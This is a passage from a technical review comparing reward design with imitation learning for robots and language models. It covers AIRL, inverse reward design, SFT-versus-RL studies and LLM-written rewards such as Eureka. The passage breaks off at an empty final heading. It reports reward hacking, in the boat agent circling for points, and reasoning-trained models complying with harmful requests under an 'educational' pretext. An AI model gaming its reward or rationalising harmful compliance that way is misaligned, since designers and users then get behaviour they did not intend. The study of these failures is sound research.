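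The reward is also more ambiguous when demonstrations involve several agents. Suppose two robots always step left when they meet in a passage. The reward could be for getting past each other or for stepping left whatever the partner does. If one of them then meets a new robot that steps right, the old robot should also step right if the reward is for passing, but if the reward is for stepping left, it steps left and they collide.

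With one agent, inverse reinforcement learning can have a better bound than cloning because the learner practises in the environment and sees the consequences of its mistakes. With several agents, Tang and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same bound on the regret gap, because the learner cannot find out by practising how the expert would have responded to a deviation.

### A fifth robot joins the table

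Suppose four robots already clear the dinner table and a fifth joins them. All the methods need some retraining, but the human work differs.

| Specification | Fifth robot is identical | Fifth robot has a new job |
|---|---|---|
| Designed dense reward | Check the weights | Write terms for the new job and its effects on the others |
| Recordings of the whole team | Record all five together | Record all five together |
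| Recordings of one robot among its teammates | Record the fifth, and the others again if they get in its way | The same |
| Recordings of each robot alone, plus a team reward | Reuse the old recordings | Record the new job |

With the dense reward, the designer may have to lower the collision penalty, because there are now 10 pairs of robots instead of 6.

Recordings of four robots working together do not show how to make room for a fifth. Suppose a team needs 50 joint recordings, with one operator per robot. The original set took 200 operator turns, and a new set for five robots takes 250. If one person instead records each robot among its teammates, at 50 recordings per robot, the fifth robot adds 50 turns if the four old policies still work and up to 250 if they don't. Recording each robot alone requires the least new work, but only because the team reward supplies the cooperation missing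 from the recordings, and somebody has to specify that reward.

On this comparison, adding an identical fifth robot disrupts joint recordings more than it disrupts a dense reward, contrary to the usual claim. The estimate is rough because Mattson, Zhang, Yu and their colleagues did not add robots to trained teams and count the extra recordings needed. Also, if each training run lasts a week, fifty turns of steering may take less time than retuning one penalty.

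Joint recordings should work better with more agents if they already include groups of different sizes, as recordings of road traffic do. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) credits PS-GAIL with first scaling up a form of imitation learning to many simulated cars, by having them all share one policy. An additional car can then use the same policy without its own demonstration. But the survey's main concern about such models is whether the simulated drivers would respond realistically to situations missing from the recordings.

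## What carries over when the rules or surroundings change?

The task can change even if no robot joins the team. For example, the host may buy a longer dinner table or decide to save the leftovers. Russell expected rewards to carry over to such changes better than policies, and Piot and colleagues found that inferred rewards sometimes did carry over better in small artificial problems. Other researchers have tested harder changes, such as moving walls, disabling a robot's legs and changing the rules of a card game.

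### A moved wall and two disabled legs

In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) inferred a reward from demonstrations in one simulated environment, then changed the environment and trained a new agent on the same reward. In one test, the agent had to reach a goal in a small maze. The demonstrations went around the left end of a wall, which the researchers then moved so that the only way past was on the right. In another test, a four-legged robot called an ant learned to run forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled two of its legs.

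Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the agent's. The agent earns reward for behaviour that looks like the demonstrator's. Inside the classifier is a score for each step from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The terms with $h$ have the same form as potential-based shaping, so they can absorb the part of the score that only guides the agent along the old route. This leaves $g$ as an estimate of the reward itself.

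It matters that $g$ depends only on the state. Suppose a robot stands at a junction with two doors. The left door leads to a goal room worth 10 points and the right door to an empty closet, and the episode ends in either room. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best achievable values are 10 in the goal room, 0 in the closet and 9 at the junction. If the inferred reward includes these values as a potential, going left earns $0.9 \times 10 - 9 = 0$ and going right earns $0.9 \times 0 - 9 = -9$. The reward in the goal room is then $10 - 10 = 0$. The robot correctly goes left.

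Now a builder swaps the two rooms. A potential-based reward that depended on the room the robot enters would now subtract 9 points for going left. But if the inferred reward depends only on the junction and the action, it still subtracts 9 points for going right, so the robot goes left into the closet. A reward of 10 for the goal room and 0 everywhere else doesn't depend on direction, so an agent retrained on it will learn to go right.

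Fu and colleagues proved a general version of this under the maximum-entropy model. If the true reward depends only on the state, and the states are well enough connected, a state-only reward that reproduces the best policy in one environment equals the true reward plus a constant, so it works under any dynamics. They also proved that only state-only rewards can work under all dynamics in this setting.

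In the altered maze, only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. When the reward could also depend on the action, the new agents tried to follow the old route, which the wall now blocked. With the state-only reward, the ant robot learned a new way of moving, turning to face forwards and crawling on its two hind legs. It scored 130 on average over five runs, compared with 316 for an agent trained on the true reward. A policy that imitated the demonstrator without recovering a reward had run almost perfectly on four legs, but it scored −59 on two.

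Restricting the reward to states can also hurt performance. On a standard running task in an unchanged environment, agents trained with a state-only reward scored 892, compared with 1,840 when the reward could also depend on actions. This is probably in part because such tasks usually penalize effort, which depends on the agent's actions. The designer therefore has to know something about the true reward before choosing which kind to infer.

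### Reading a written reward as evidence

A hand-written reward can be tied to its test environments too, because designers usually stop changing it once the robot behaves well there. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. In one experiment, the reward gives 1 point for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Alice's test maps contain no lava, so the reward does not include it. When the robot later encounters lava on the shortest route, it drives into it.

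Their remedy is to treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants, and to take into account where Alice tested it. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights Alice wrote, $w^*$ the weights that would express what Alice wants, and $\tilde M$ the test environment. The method assumes that

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \tilde w, \tilde M\big]\Big)$$

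Here $\phi(\xi)$ lists the feature totals of a path $\xi$, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. The expectation is the true return the robot would earn in the test environment by following the written reward. Alice is therefore more likely to write a reward that produces good behaviour there, and $\beta$ sets how reliably she does so. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the likely true weights from the written ones.

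On Alice's maps, a reward that penalizes lava and a reward that ignores it produce the same paths. If neither was more plausible beforehand, the robot should consider them equally likely, even though Alice wrote down only one.

The researchers also give an approximation that turns the written reward into demonstrations. The robot works out what the reward would have made it do on the test map, treats that behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it $\beta$ times, and runs maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on those demonstrations.

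The robot then has many possible rewards and must choose a route. Suppose a shortcut across one square of lava saves 2 points, and the possible rewards for lava are −10, 0 and 10. Compared with the long way round, the shortcut is worth −8, 2 or 12. The average is 2, so a robot that plans with the average takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst of the possible rewards, so it takes the long way.

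In tests on simulated maps with 5% lava, robots that combined the inference with worst-case planning avoided the lava much more reliably than robots that followed the written reward literally. Avoiding lava was harder when the robot first sorted each square into one of the known terrain types, because the sorting program could mistake lava for the target.

A cautious robot also misses good things. It would go around the unfamiliar square even if the square held a pot of gold. At the dinner table, it might leave the first candle it sees, although the host wanted everything cleared. The researchers suggest that the robot should ask the designer about unfamiliar cases. This would prevent some accidents after a change, but someone would still have to specify the reward for a candle.

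### One reward for each environment

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* uses the same kind of inference to save the designer work. Normally a designer looks for one set of weights that works in every test environment, and a change that corrects the robot in one kitchen can spoil its behaviour in another. In the study, people instead tuned a separate reward for each environment, and a program combined these rewards into an estimate of the true one.

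Thirty people tried both methods on grid-world navigation with five test maps. Another 60 tuned four weights for a robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Across the two experiments, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average and reduced regret by 69.8% in environments the participants had not seen. Regret is the difference between the true reward the robot could have earned and what it did earn.

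Separate rewards had less of an advantage in some conditions. In further tests with 3, 7 or 9 grid maps, the difference in time was no longer statistically significant, though regret was still lower with separate rewards. The two methods also did about equally well when every map contained all five terrain types, because participants had to balance all the weights at once with either method.

These figures measure tuning more than deciding what the robot should do, since participants saw the correct path and only had to find weights that produced it. The method could make it easier to add a kitchen later, because the designer would write one new reward and combine it with the old ones. The study did not test this, because it gave participants all their environments at the start.

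### Two checks in place of a hundred lines

*DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) gives one of the few published figures for the effort of designing a dense reward. The hand-written reward for opening cabinet doors in ManiSkill, a set of robot tasks, has over 100 lines of code and more than 20 numbers to tune. It measures such things as the distance from the gripper to the handle, the angle of the gripper and the speed of the door. According to its designers, the reward took over a month to write.

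Mu and colleagues replaced the earlier code with two yes-or-no checks: whether the robot has grasped the handle, and whether the door is open far enough. The benchmark's success test already included a third check, that the door has stopped moving. The new code has seven lines and one adjustable number, which they left at its default value.

The checks divide the task into stages. For each stage $k$, a classifier $D_k$ learns to tell attempts that got past the stage from attempts that did not. The reward for reaching state $s'$ in stage $k$ is

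$$R(s') = k + \tfrac{1}{3}\tanh\big(D_k(s')\big)$$

The output of $\tanh$ is between −1 and 1, so rewards lie between 0.67 and 1.33 in stage 1 and between 1.67 and 2.33 in stage 2. A robot always gets a higher reward in a later stage than in an earlier one, and the classifier rewards progress within each stage.

This classifier stays useful after training because successful and failed attempts remain different. A classifier that compares the agent with a demonstrator can no longer tell them apart once the agent imitates well, so its output approaches one half everywhere and gives a new agent no guidance.

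The researchers learned rewards on one set of objects and used them to train new agents on another:

| Task | Objects used to learn the reward | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing an object | 74 | About 1,600 |
| Turning on a faucet | 10 | 50 |
| Opening a cabinet door | 4 | 6 |

The learned rewards did better than rewards based only on the stage the robot had reached. They did about as well as the hand-written rewards for picking up objects and turning faucets, but worse for opening doors. The month of human work went into the hand-written door reward, so the largest documented saving in labor is on the task where the learned reward fell short.

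The hand-written rewards did not need rewriting for the new objects either. The cabinet code uses the position of whichever handle the robot has to pull, so one function works for every cabinet. Writing it took a lot of work, but that work came at the start, as it did for OpenAI Five, whose reward changed little over months of game updates.

Choosing the stages still takes some judgement. With only a final test of success, the learned reward for picking up objects could not train agents on new objects. With two stages it worked, but more slowly than with three. The exact thresholds mattered less. Counting an object as placed within 10 centimetres of its destination instead of 2.5, while keeping the test of final success the same, made little difference to training.

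The experiments also used 100 to 200 demonstrations per task, taken from agents already trained by reinforcement learning. The method can work without demonstrations, but these results do not show a robot learning from two checks alone. Mu and colleagues also left out single-door cabinets because robots could easily learn to open them by kicking the side of the door.

### A new recording for the same reward

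In motion tracking, a designer writes a reward that refers to a recording. The robot earns more the more closely its body matches the recorded body at the same moment. A simple version is

$$r_t = e^{-d_t}$$

where $d_t$ measures the difference between the two poses at time $t$. A perfect match earns 1 point, and a difference of 1 earns 0.37. To teach a cartwheel instead of a walk, the designer supplies a recording of a cartwheel. The recorded poses change, but the formula does not.

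Behavioural cloning cannot directly use motion capture of a person doing a cartwheel, because the recording shows where the arms and legs go but not what commands a robot's motors need. The robot can instead find these commands by trial and error, using a tracking reward that measures how closely each attempt matches the recording. If its legs get heavier or the floor gets more slippery, the robot can practise again with the same recording and reward, provided the movement is still physically possible.

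*DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) used example movements in this way to teach skills to simulated characters. *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) brought motion tracking to a real humanoid robot, which learned jumping spins, sprints and cartwheels from human movements. Several projects have since extended the approach. *HoloMotion-2 Technical Report* (2026) follows HoloMotion-1 and SONIC, a 2025 project to scale up motion tracking. *RedirectMimic* (2026) lists as related work two other 2026 systems, OmniTrack and PGMT, which aim at general motion tracking, where one controller can follow many different movements.

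A tracking reward measures how closely a robot copies a recorded movement, not whether the movement achieves its purpose. A robot that copies a recorded walk exactly will walk into a chair in its path if the chair was not there during the recording. Liao and colleagues deal with this by combining the learned movements in one diffusion policy, a network that produces movements by gradually removing noise from random ones. While the robot is operating, a simple cost function steers this process, for example by penalising movements that end too close to an obstacle. The robot can then walk to a chosen point, follow a joystick or avoid obstacles without further training.

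Changing the goal therefore requires a new cost function, but no new recordings. People have to collect and prepare the movements, design the tracking reward and write a short cost for each task. None of these projects shows how much work this saves compared with writing a separate reward for every movement, but the number of reward formulas need not grow with the number of recordings.

### New rules for a language model

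In the tests with mazes, ants and cabinets, a new agent trained after the change. A language model can instead read the new rule in its instructions and try to follow it immediately. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the model succeeds. SFT is supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioural cloning on written answers, and RL is reinforcement learning.

The first task is a card game. The model sees four cards and must use each value once to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and the instructions give the new values. With an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, a correct answer is $10 \times 3 - 6 \times 1$ under the old rule and $(13 - 6 + 1) \times 3$ under the new one. A model that still counts the king as 10 will get the answer wrong under the new rule, however good its arithmetic is.

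The second task is to follow directions through a city. The model trains with compass commands such as "north" and "east", then has to use commands such as "left" and "slightly right". Each task has a version in text and a version with images.

The researchers first trained an 11-billion-parameter model on demonstrations. They then trained it further from that point with either more demonstrations or reinforcement learning, using equal computation for each. The table gives the results under the new rules, as the share of card problems solved and the share of correct steps on the city routes.

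| Task | After initial training | More demonstrations | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

More demonstrations made the model worse at every task when the rules changed, while reinforcement learning made it better. The same happened when only the images changed. After training on routes in New York, the model with reinforcement learning completed 77.8% of 18 test routes in nine cities around the world, compared with 11.1% for the model with more demonstrations.

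The improvements on the new card rules were only 3 to 4 percentage points, however, and the models still failed most of those problems. The improvements also depended on letting the model try again after a wrong answer during reinforcement learning. Success under the new rules rose by 0.5 points when the model had one attempt per problem and by 6 points when it had ten.

The reward that Chu and colleagues call outcome-based reflects more than the final result. In the card game, a correct equation earns 5 points, a legal but wrong one loses 1, and one that uses numbers not on the cards loses 2. In the navigation task, the model earns 1 point for each correct action. This reward requires knowing the right action at every point on the route, which is the same information that a demonstration contains. With the reward, however, the model tries an action before finding out whether it was right.

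Reinforcement learning also needed the initial demonstrations. Without them, every run on the card game failed, because the model gave long, rambling answers from which the program could not extract a solution to reward. But reinforcement learning could not repair a model that had trained on demonstrations for so long that it got less than 1% of steps right under the new navigation commands.

### The training method or the examples?

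Chu and colleagues blamed the training method. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) takes the same view, attributing the memorising to the structure of the training objective. As a check, Chu and colleagues trained a model on recordings that included wrong answers and corrections, and it still got worse under the new rule. But those recordings still used a single rule for the face cards, so the model could learn to reproduce them without using that part of its instructions.

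In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation with the same card game and with Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained models to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right", then told them to use the numbers 1 to 4 instead. The models failed completely. When the researchers kept the new instruction but accepted only the old words, one model succeeded 93% of the time. It could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the new instruction.

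The researchers then varied the instructions during training. In Sokoban, they used random words for the four directions in each example, and in the card game they used several sets of values for the face cards. Separately, they added written reasoning to the answers in the examples. The table shows the results for one of their two models, Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Sokoban with numbered commands | Face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 11, 12 and 13 |
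|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0% | 23% | 6% |
| Answers, varied instructions | 89% | 71% | 7% |
| Reasoning | 80% | 90% | 86% |
| Reasoning, varied instructions | 98% | 93% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | 69% | 80% | 80% |

Varied instructions solved the problem when only the names or familiar values changed. They hardly helped with Chu and colleagues' own rule, which also requires arithmetic with numbers above 10. The models needed examples of reasoning to handle that rule. A designer who relies on varied demonstrations therefore has to anticipate the kind of change and prepare examples that help with it.

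The comparison probably slightly overstates how well every method performs, because Lin and colleagues chose the version of each model with the best average score on these tests. The reasoning demonstrations worked well, but producing them required a reward, because they came from another model that had first learned each task by reinforcement learning. The researchers kept only that model's correct answers.

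Training for longer can help too. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long written solutions. After one pass through the data, a 14-billion-parameter model had improved at mathematics but gained little in some other subjects and got worse in others, as earlier studies had found. After eight passes, its score had risen from 37.5% before training to 55.1% on a programming test, and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions.

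Poorer solutions lowered the same two scores to 20.4% and 38.4%. Weaker models learned to write long answers but did not reason much better. The training that improved reasoning also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, sometimes with reasoning that described the purpose as educational. A model can therefore do well in new subjects and still lose other behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests.

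Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, suggest that the amount of data may explain why reinforcement learning appears to generalize better than cloning. In their reinforcement learning runs, a model tried each mathematics problem eight times, while the usual comparison gives the cloned model one correct solution per problem. On twelve kinds of reasoning outside mathematics, cloning with about 15,000 solutions did worse than reinforcement learning. With 39,000 correct solutions, as many as the reinforcement learning model had found during training, cloning came close. After the researchers added about 98,000 failed attempts, which may still contain useful steps, the two methods did about equally well.

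The best set of examples produced a better model than reinforcement learning did, but 90% of those examples came from a model that had already been trained on the same problems by reinforcement learning. The other 10% came from a larger model. With one solution per problem, examples from the larger model alone led to worse results outside mathematics than examples from the model trained by reinforcement learning. Cloning can therefore match reinforcement learning on new kinds of problem, but in this experiment it did so largely by imitating a model trained by reinforcement learning.

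The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that unfavourable training conditions may explain much of the poor generalisation found in earlier studies. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the training examples to narrow the gap in models that handle images. Most of these experiments use small models and problems whose answers a program can check, so they are weaker evidence about tasks where good answers are hard to tell from bad ones.

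Variety in the demonstrations can also affect what a model later learns from a reward. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) compares two sets of about 13,600 recordings of agents using a computer's command line, one covering a narrow range of skills and the other a wide range. The models trained on the two sets scored about the same after cloning, but the one trained on the wider range did much better after reinforcement learning.

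*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) reports a similar effect on puzzles that a program generates and checks. One model was first trained on varied solutions, and another on solutions that resembled each other. Both then went through the same reinforcement learning, which included puzzle families missing from their demonstrations. On those families, the model trained on varied solutions solved 16.9 percentage points more of the problems when each model had eight attempts per problem.

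## Can language models write the rewards?

A dense reward is a computer program, and language models are good at writing programs. They can draft a reward in seconds, while the hand-written one for opening cabinet doors took over a month. But nobody knows whether a draft works until a policy has trained on it. Most methods therefore put the model through the same trial and error that human designers use:

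1. A person describes the goal in a sentence or two and supplies code that describes the environment, including variables such as the positions of a robot's fingertips.
2. The language model writes a reward function, usually a weighted sum of several terms.
3. A new policy trains on that reward, usually in simulation.
4. A person, a program or another model judges how well the policy does the task.
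5. The language model receives the verdict, often with a record of how each term changed during training, and revises the reward. The cycle then repeats from step 3.

The prompt can be generic. *RF-Agent* (2026) uses one that gives the model the role of reward engineer and shows the form the reward function should take.

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used a person as the judge. It gave GPT-4 a one-sentence instruction and a compact, expert-written description of the environment. On 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks, the resulting rewards worked about as well as expert-written ones or better. When the task was opening a cabinet door, for example, policies learned faster with a generated reward.

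A short instruction can leave out something important. When Xie and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a reward that would make a four-legged robot lie down, they did not specify which way up. GPT-4 corrected the reward after a comment on the video of the trained robot. On a harder task, stacking one cube on another, two rounds of comments raised success from zero to almost 100% for some rewards. Rewards with worse first drafts improved less.

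### Eureka

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human judge with a score that came with each task, such as the success rate. GPT-4 received the environment's source code without its reward and wrote 16 rewards. After a policy had trained on each, GPT-4 received the best reward and its training record, then wrote 16 more. Each search had five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches for each task, which produced 400 candidate rewards per task.

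Writing many drafts protects against bugs. If half of all drafts crashed, all 16 drafts in a batch would crash only about once in 65,000 rounds. Later rounds correct subtler mistakes. In one example, a robot hand had to turn an object. The first draft added the distance $d$ between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so the hand earned more by staying away. A revision replaced this term with $e^{-10d}$, which is 1 at zero distance and falls as the hand moves away. The term-by-term training record helped GPT-4 make such revisions. When GPT-4 received only the task score, the average result on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

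Eureka's rewards outperformed human-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% (24 tasks) appears to include ties, since in the detailed results Eureka matched or exceeded the human rewards on all nine tasks in one group and 15 of 20 in the other.

The human-written rewards were the dense rewards supplied with the benchmarks, written by the researchers who designed the tasks. These rewards had one advantage, since the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned to suit them. But human designers did not get the same 400 attempts. The comparison therefore shows that a large automatic search can beat a good existing reward, but not that GPT-4 designs better rewards than a human given the same number of training runs.

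On several tasks, Eureka searches that started from the human reward beat both that reward and the ordinary Eureka search. Ma, Liang and colleagues suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less good at turning them into a reward.

The task score could also miss things that people care about. In one test, a person described what was wrong with a simulated humanoid's running, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. The robot then ran slightly slower, but most of the 20 viewers preferred its running to that of the robot trained for the best score.

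### Racing from one sentence

Eureka needs a numerical measure of success, which can be as hard to write as a reward. This was a problem for Sony AI's racing program, Sophy, because good racing includes sportsmanship. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) tried to produce a comparable driver from one instruction: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship".

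In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten rewards. A filter kept the five that agreed best with earlier judgements of driving, and a separate agent trained on each one. A vision-language model, which can process images as well as text, then compared every pair of agents, using video and numerical data from up to three minutes of driving, in 15-second clips. One of the researchers watched the winning agent and wrote comments for the next round.

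Each search therefore used 20 training runs at a fifth of the normal length, which is as much training as four full runs. A full run takes about ten days on one high-end graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. The researchers then did three full-length training runs with the final reward.

The finished agents started last in a four-lap race against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. An agent was counted as finishing last if it spent too long off the track or touching other cars. The researchers ran ten searches with the full method and ten with each of two simpler versions. One version wrote and trained a single reward per round, and the other replaced the human comments with a language model's.

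| Result | Full method | One reward per round | No human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches whose agent stayed within the limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Searches whose agent finished higher than Sophy on average | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Best agent's average distance from the leading car | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m |

Sophy averaged 318 metres from the leading car, and an expert human player averaged 549. The limits on contact and leaving the track came from the worst of five Sophy agents. This favoured Sophy, because none of its agents could exceed them. The 243 metres, however, is the best result from ten searches. All the races used one car on one track, so the experiment does not show whether the rewards would work with other cars or tracks.

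The human comments mattered more than the number of rewards. Without them, the rewards tended to get worse from round to round and most of the final agents broke the limits, even though each search trained five times as many rewards as the version with one reward per round.

The vision-language model was a fairly good judge. Its judgments matched those of people familiar with the game on 74% of comparisons, while those people agreed with each other on 79%. With video alone, the match fell to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the model relied heavily on the numerical data. *RDA* (2026) also uses a vision-language model to judge recordings of trained policies.

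The filter probably contributed little. It ranked rewards reliably only after about 100 comparisons, but a whole search produced 40. A larger collection of comparisons might make it useful, since checking a reward against old recordings takes much less computation than training on it.

Choosing weights was still difficult. Every generated reward included terms for progress, collisions and staying on the track, much like Sophy's own. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues took two unsuccessful rewards and adjusted their weights until their scores on recorded driving almost perfectly matched those of the best reward. One retrained agent improved, but the other finished higher while colliding more. Matching a good reward's scores therefore doesn't guarantee the same behaviour after training.

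The method also produced driving styles that nobody had trained in this game before. It took one search to produce an agent that raced in reverse and another to produce one that drifted around corners, although the researchers judged both only by watching them.

### Letting the model plan the search

Eureka follows a fixed rule of keeping the best reward from the last round and revising it. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) found that such rules waste information. In a search method that used a tree of past rewards, 77% of 684 candidates neither improved on the best so far nor appeared in a later prompt. These candidates had taken as much training as the successful ones, but the language model could not learn from them.

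Their alternative gives a language-model agent access to the full history, including scores, training curves and error messages. The agent can search these files, keep notes on what it thinks went wrong, and write the next batch of rewards, but it cannot alter the recorded results. Following a simple schedule, it tries new designs for five rounds, then refines the best one, and returns to new designs after 20 rounds in a row without improvement.

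With 128 training runs per task, this agent reached an average success rate of 91.8% on ten tasks for a pair of robot hands. Eureka reached 79.2% with the same language model and number of runs, and training on success alone reached 1.4%. These figures are the best scores found during each search, with one random seed, so they probably overstate how well every method's rewards would do in new training runs.

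The benefit depended on the task and the language model. In a simulated power grid, where feedback is rare, the agent's reward kept the grid running through more four-week scenarios than any other, and most of the competing methods completed none. In traffic signal control, where feedback about delays comes at every step, all the methods performed about equally well. A language model without step-by-step reasoning gained almost nothing from the same procedure.

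Urgun and Gungor tested a similar idea with two cooks in *Overcooked*, using GPT-6.1 Sol. Each search used at most the equivalent of six full training runs. They compared a Eureka-style loop with an agent that could inspect files and run short experiments. A second version of the agent also had a diagnostic tool, which replayed recorded moments and compared the reward for acting with the reward for standing still. For example, if starting an incomplete soup earned as much as standing still, the result showed the agent which term to examine. The table gives the average points per episode in two kitchens.

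| Reward | Forced Coordination | Asymmetric Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, with shared bonuses | 66 | 195 |
| Eureka-style loop | 65 | 345 |
| Agent without the diagnostic tool | 37 | 372 |
| Agent with the diagnostic tool | 87 | 380 |

Access to more information did not always help. In Forced Coordination, the agent without the diagnostic tool did worse than the simpler loop, although both agents started from a worse reward, which gave bonuses only to the acting cook. With twice as much training, cooks using the loop's reward scored 163 points and those using the diagnostic agent's scored 168, so the difference was largely in how fast the cooks learned. Urgun and Gungor ran each search only once, so it is hard to tell a better method from a lucky search.

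### Does the human effort fall or move?

The model takes over the writing of terms and the choice of weights, at the price of many training runs:

| Method | Training runs per task | What judges the result |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 1, or 3 with two rounds of comments | A person watching videos |
| Urgun and Gungor | Equivalent of up to 6 | The game's score |
| Ma, Subramanian and colleagues | 20 short runs, then the final training | A vision-language model and a person |
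| Li and colleagues | 72 or 128 | The benchmark's score |
| Ma, Liang and colleagues | 400 | The benchmark's score |

The runs differ greatly in length, so the table does not rank the methods by cost. Li and colleagues' robot-hand runs took about an hour each on average, so a search that trains one reward at a time takes about 128 hours in total. A short Gran Turismo run takes about two days. The language model is usually cheaper than the training. Su and colleagues put a GPT-4 call at 1 to 10 cents, so 400 calls would cost at most 40 dollars. An agent that searches its own history uses more tokens. Li and colleagues' agent processed about 177,000 input tokens per candidate, 45 times as many as Eureka.

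People still had to prepare the problem. The Gran Turismo researchers made sure the variables they gave the model had clear names and comments. Urgun and Gungor designed a separate diagnostic for each game. Ma, Liang and colleagues taught a simulated hand to spin a pen, but had to divide the training into two stages. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random positions, then to follow a spinning pattern. Policies trained on either stage alone could not complete a single spin.

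Someone also has to decide how to judge the policies and check those judgments. An automatic score saves the most human time, but the search then optimises whatever that score measures. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their agent receives only text and numbers, so it cannot detect when a robot gets a high score by moving unnaturally. A person watching the videos might notice, but watching all 128 policies would bring back much of the work the search was meant to save. Showing a person only the best agent in each round, as in Gran Turismo, is a reasonable compromise.

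The evidence suggests that using language models to write rewards reduces human effort for people who already have a simulator and a trustworthy score. Everyone else spends much of that effort building them instead. None of these studies measured the hours spent on writing rewards by hand or on building the simulator and score. When a task changes, rerunning the search for a reward takes a full set of training runs, while a designer who knows the old reward may need to change only one weight.

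### Two agents or twenty

Su and colleagues argue that written goals, unlike hand-tuned reward weights, still apply when the team size or setting changes. Their example is the instruction "minimize collisions while maximizing throughput", which they expect to suit a team of 20 as well as a pair, and a hospital as well as a warehouse.

The sentence still applies to 20 agents, but the agents train on the reward a model writes from it. If that reward has a fixed penalty for each collision, 20 robots may score higher by standing still, as ten would at the dinner table. The model could write a smaller penalty for the larger team, but that would require another search, with more training runs and checks.

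The sentence also doesn't specify how to weigh collisions against dishes. One draft of the reward might produce fast robots that bump into each other and another might produce slow robots that never touch, and both would fit the instruction. Su and colleagues accept that different models may write substantially different rewards from the same words. Their comparison is also uneven because it sets a sentence against a finished program. An engineer can write rewards by hand from the same sentence, which would also stay the same when the number of robots changes.

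Su and colleagues report that demonstrations of language-based coordination typically involve 2 to 10 agents. Li and colleagues included a larger case in their traffic tests, a four-by-four grid of junctions with a separate learner at each. But they ran a new search for each road network, so they did not test whether one reward works for several sizes. Wei, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Reinforcement Learning Reward Design Framework with Large Language Model*, coordinated trucks that save fuel by driving close together. Their generated rewards did about 10% better on average than expert-written ones across six simulated scenarios. This supports using language models for multi-agent rewards, but the study did not test a fixed specification on a growing fleet.

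*LAMARL* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had the largest team, with 30 simulated robots that had to spread out evenly inside shapes such as letters. A language model wrote the reward once, before training. Each robot earned 1 point if it was inside the shape, was not colliding and had finished exploring nearby free space. Otherwise it earned 0. The researchers also used the method on eight physical robots, after changing the collision and sensing distances. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) counts LAMARL among the few such systems tested on hardware.

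This reward suits different team sizes because it depends on a robot's immediate surroundings. A robot takes account of at most six neighbours, whether the team has 8 members or 30. A person could write a reward with the same property, so the local form of the reward explains the result at least as much as the use of language does.

Zhu and colleagues' method also needed a lot of human guidance. They gave o1-preview, a 2024 model, ready-made functions for the task and a series of questions to work through. With both, it produced correct code in 68.5% of 200 attempts. The rate fell to 2.5% without the functions, and to 1% without the functions or the questions. Newer models may need less help.

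The generated reward was not enough by itself for the harder shapes. The language model had also written a simple controller that pulled robots towards the shape and away from each other, and training penalised departures from it. Without this controller, the robots took almost twice as long to learn and still collided when forming an L or a T. Robots trained with both the generated reward and the controller covered 58% of the target area on average, compared with 56% for robots trained on a hand-written reward and no controller. Because only one group had the controller, the comparison does not show that the generated reward was better.

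## What errors does each method make, and does combining them help?

A person or language model writing a reward must choose measurable events to stand for what the designer wants. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent on a boat-racing game, and it learned to spin in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites this as an example of reward hacking. The points came with the game, so designers can make this kind of error without writing the reward themselves. Training on recordings of people racing would probably have prevented the circling, but recordings cause other errors, and so does a reward for winning.

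### Flaws that only stronger agents find

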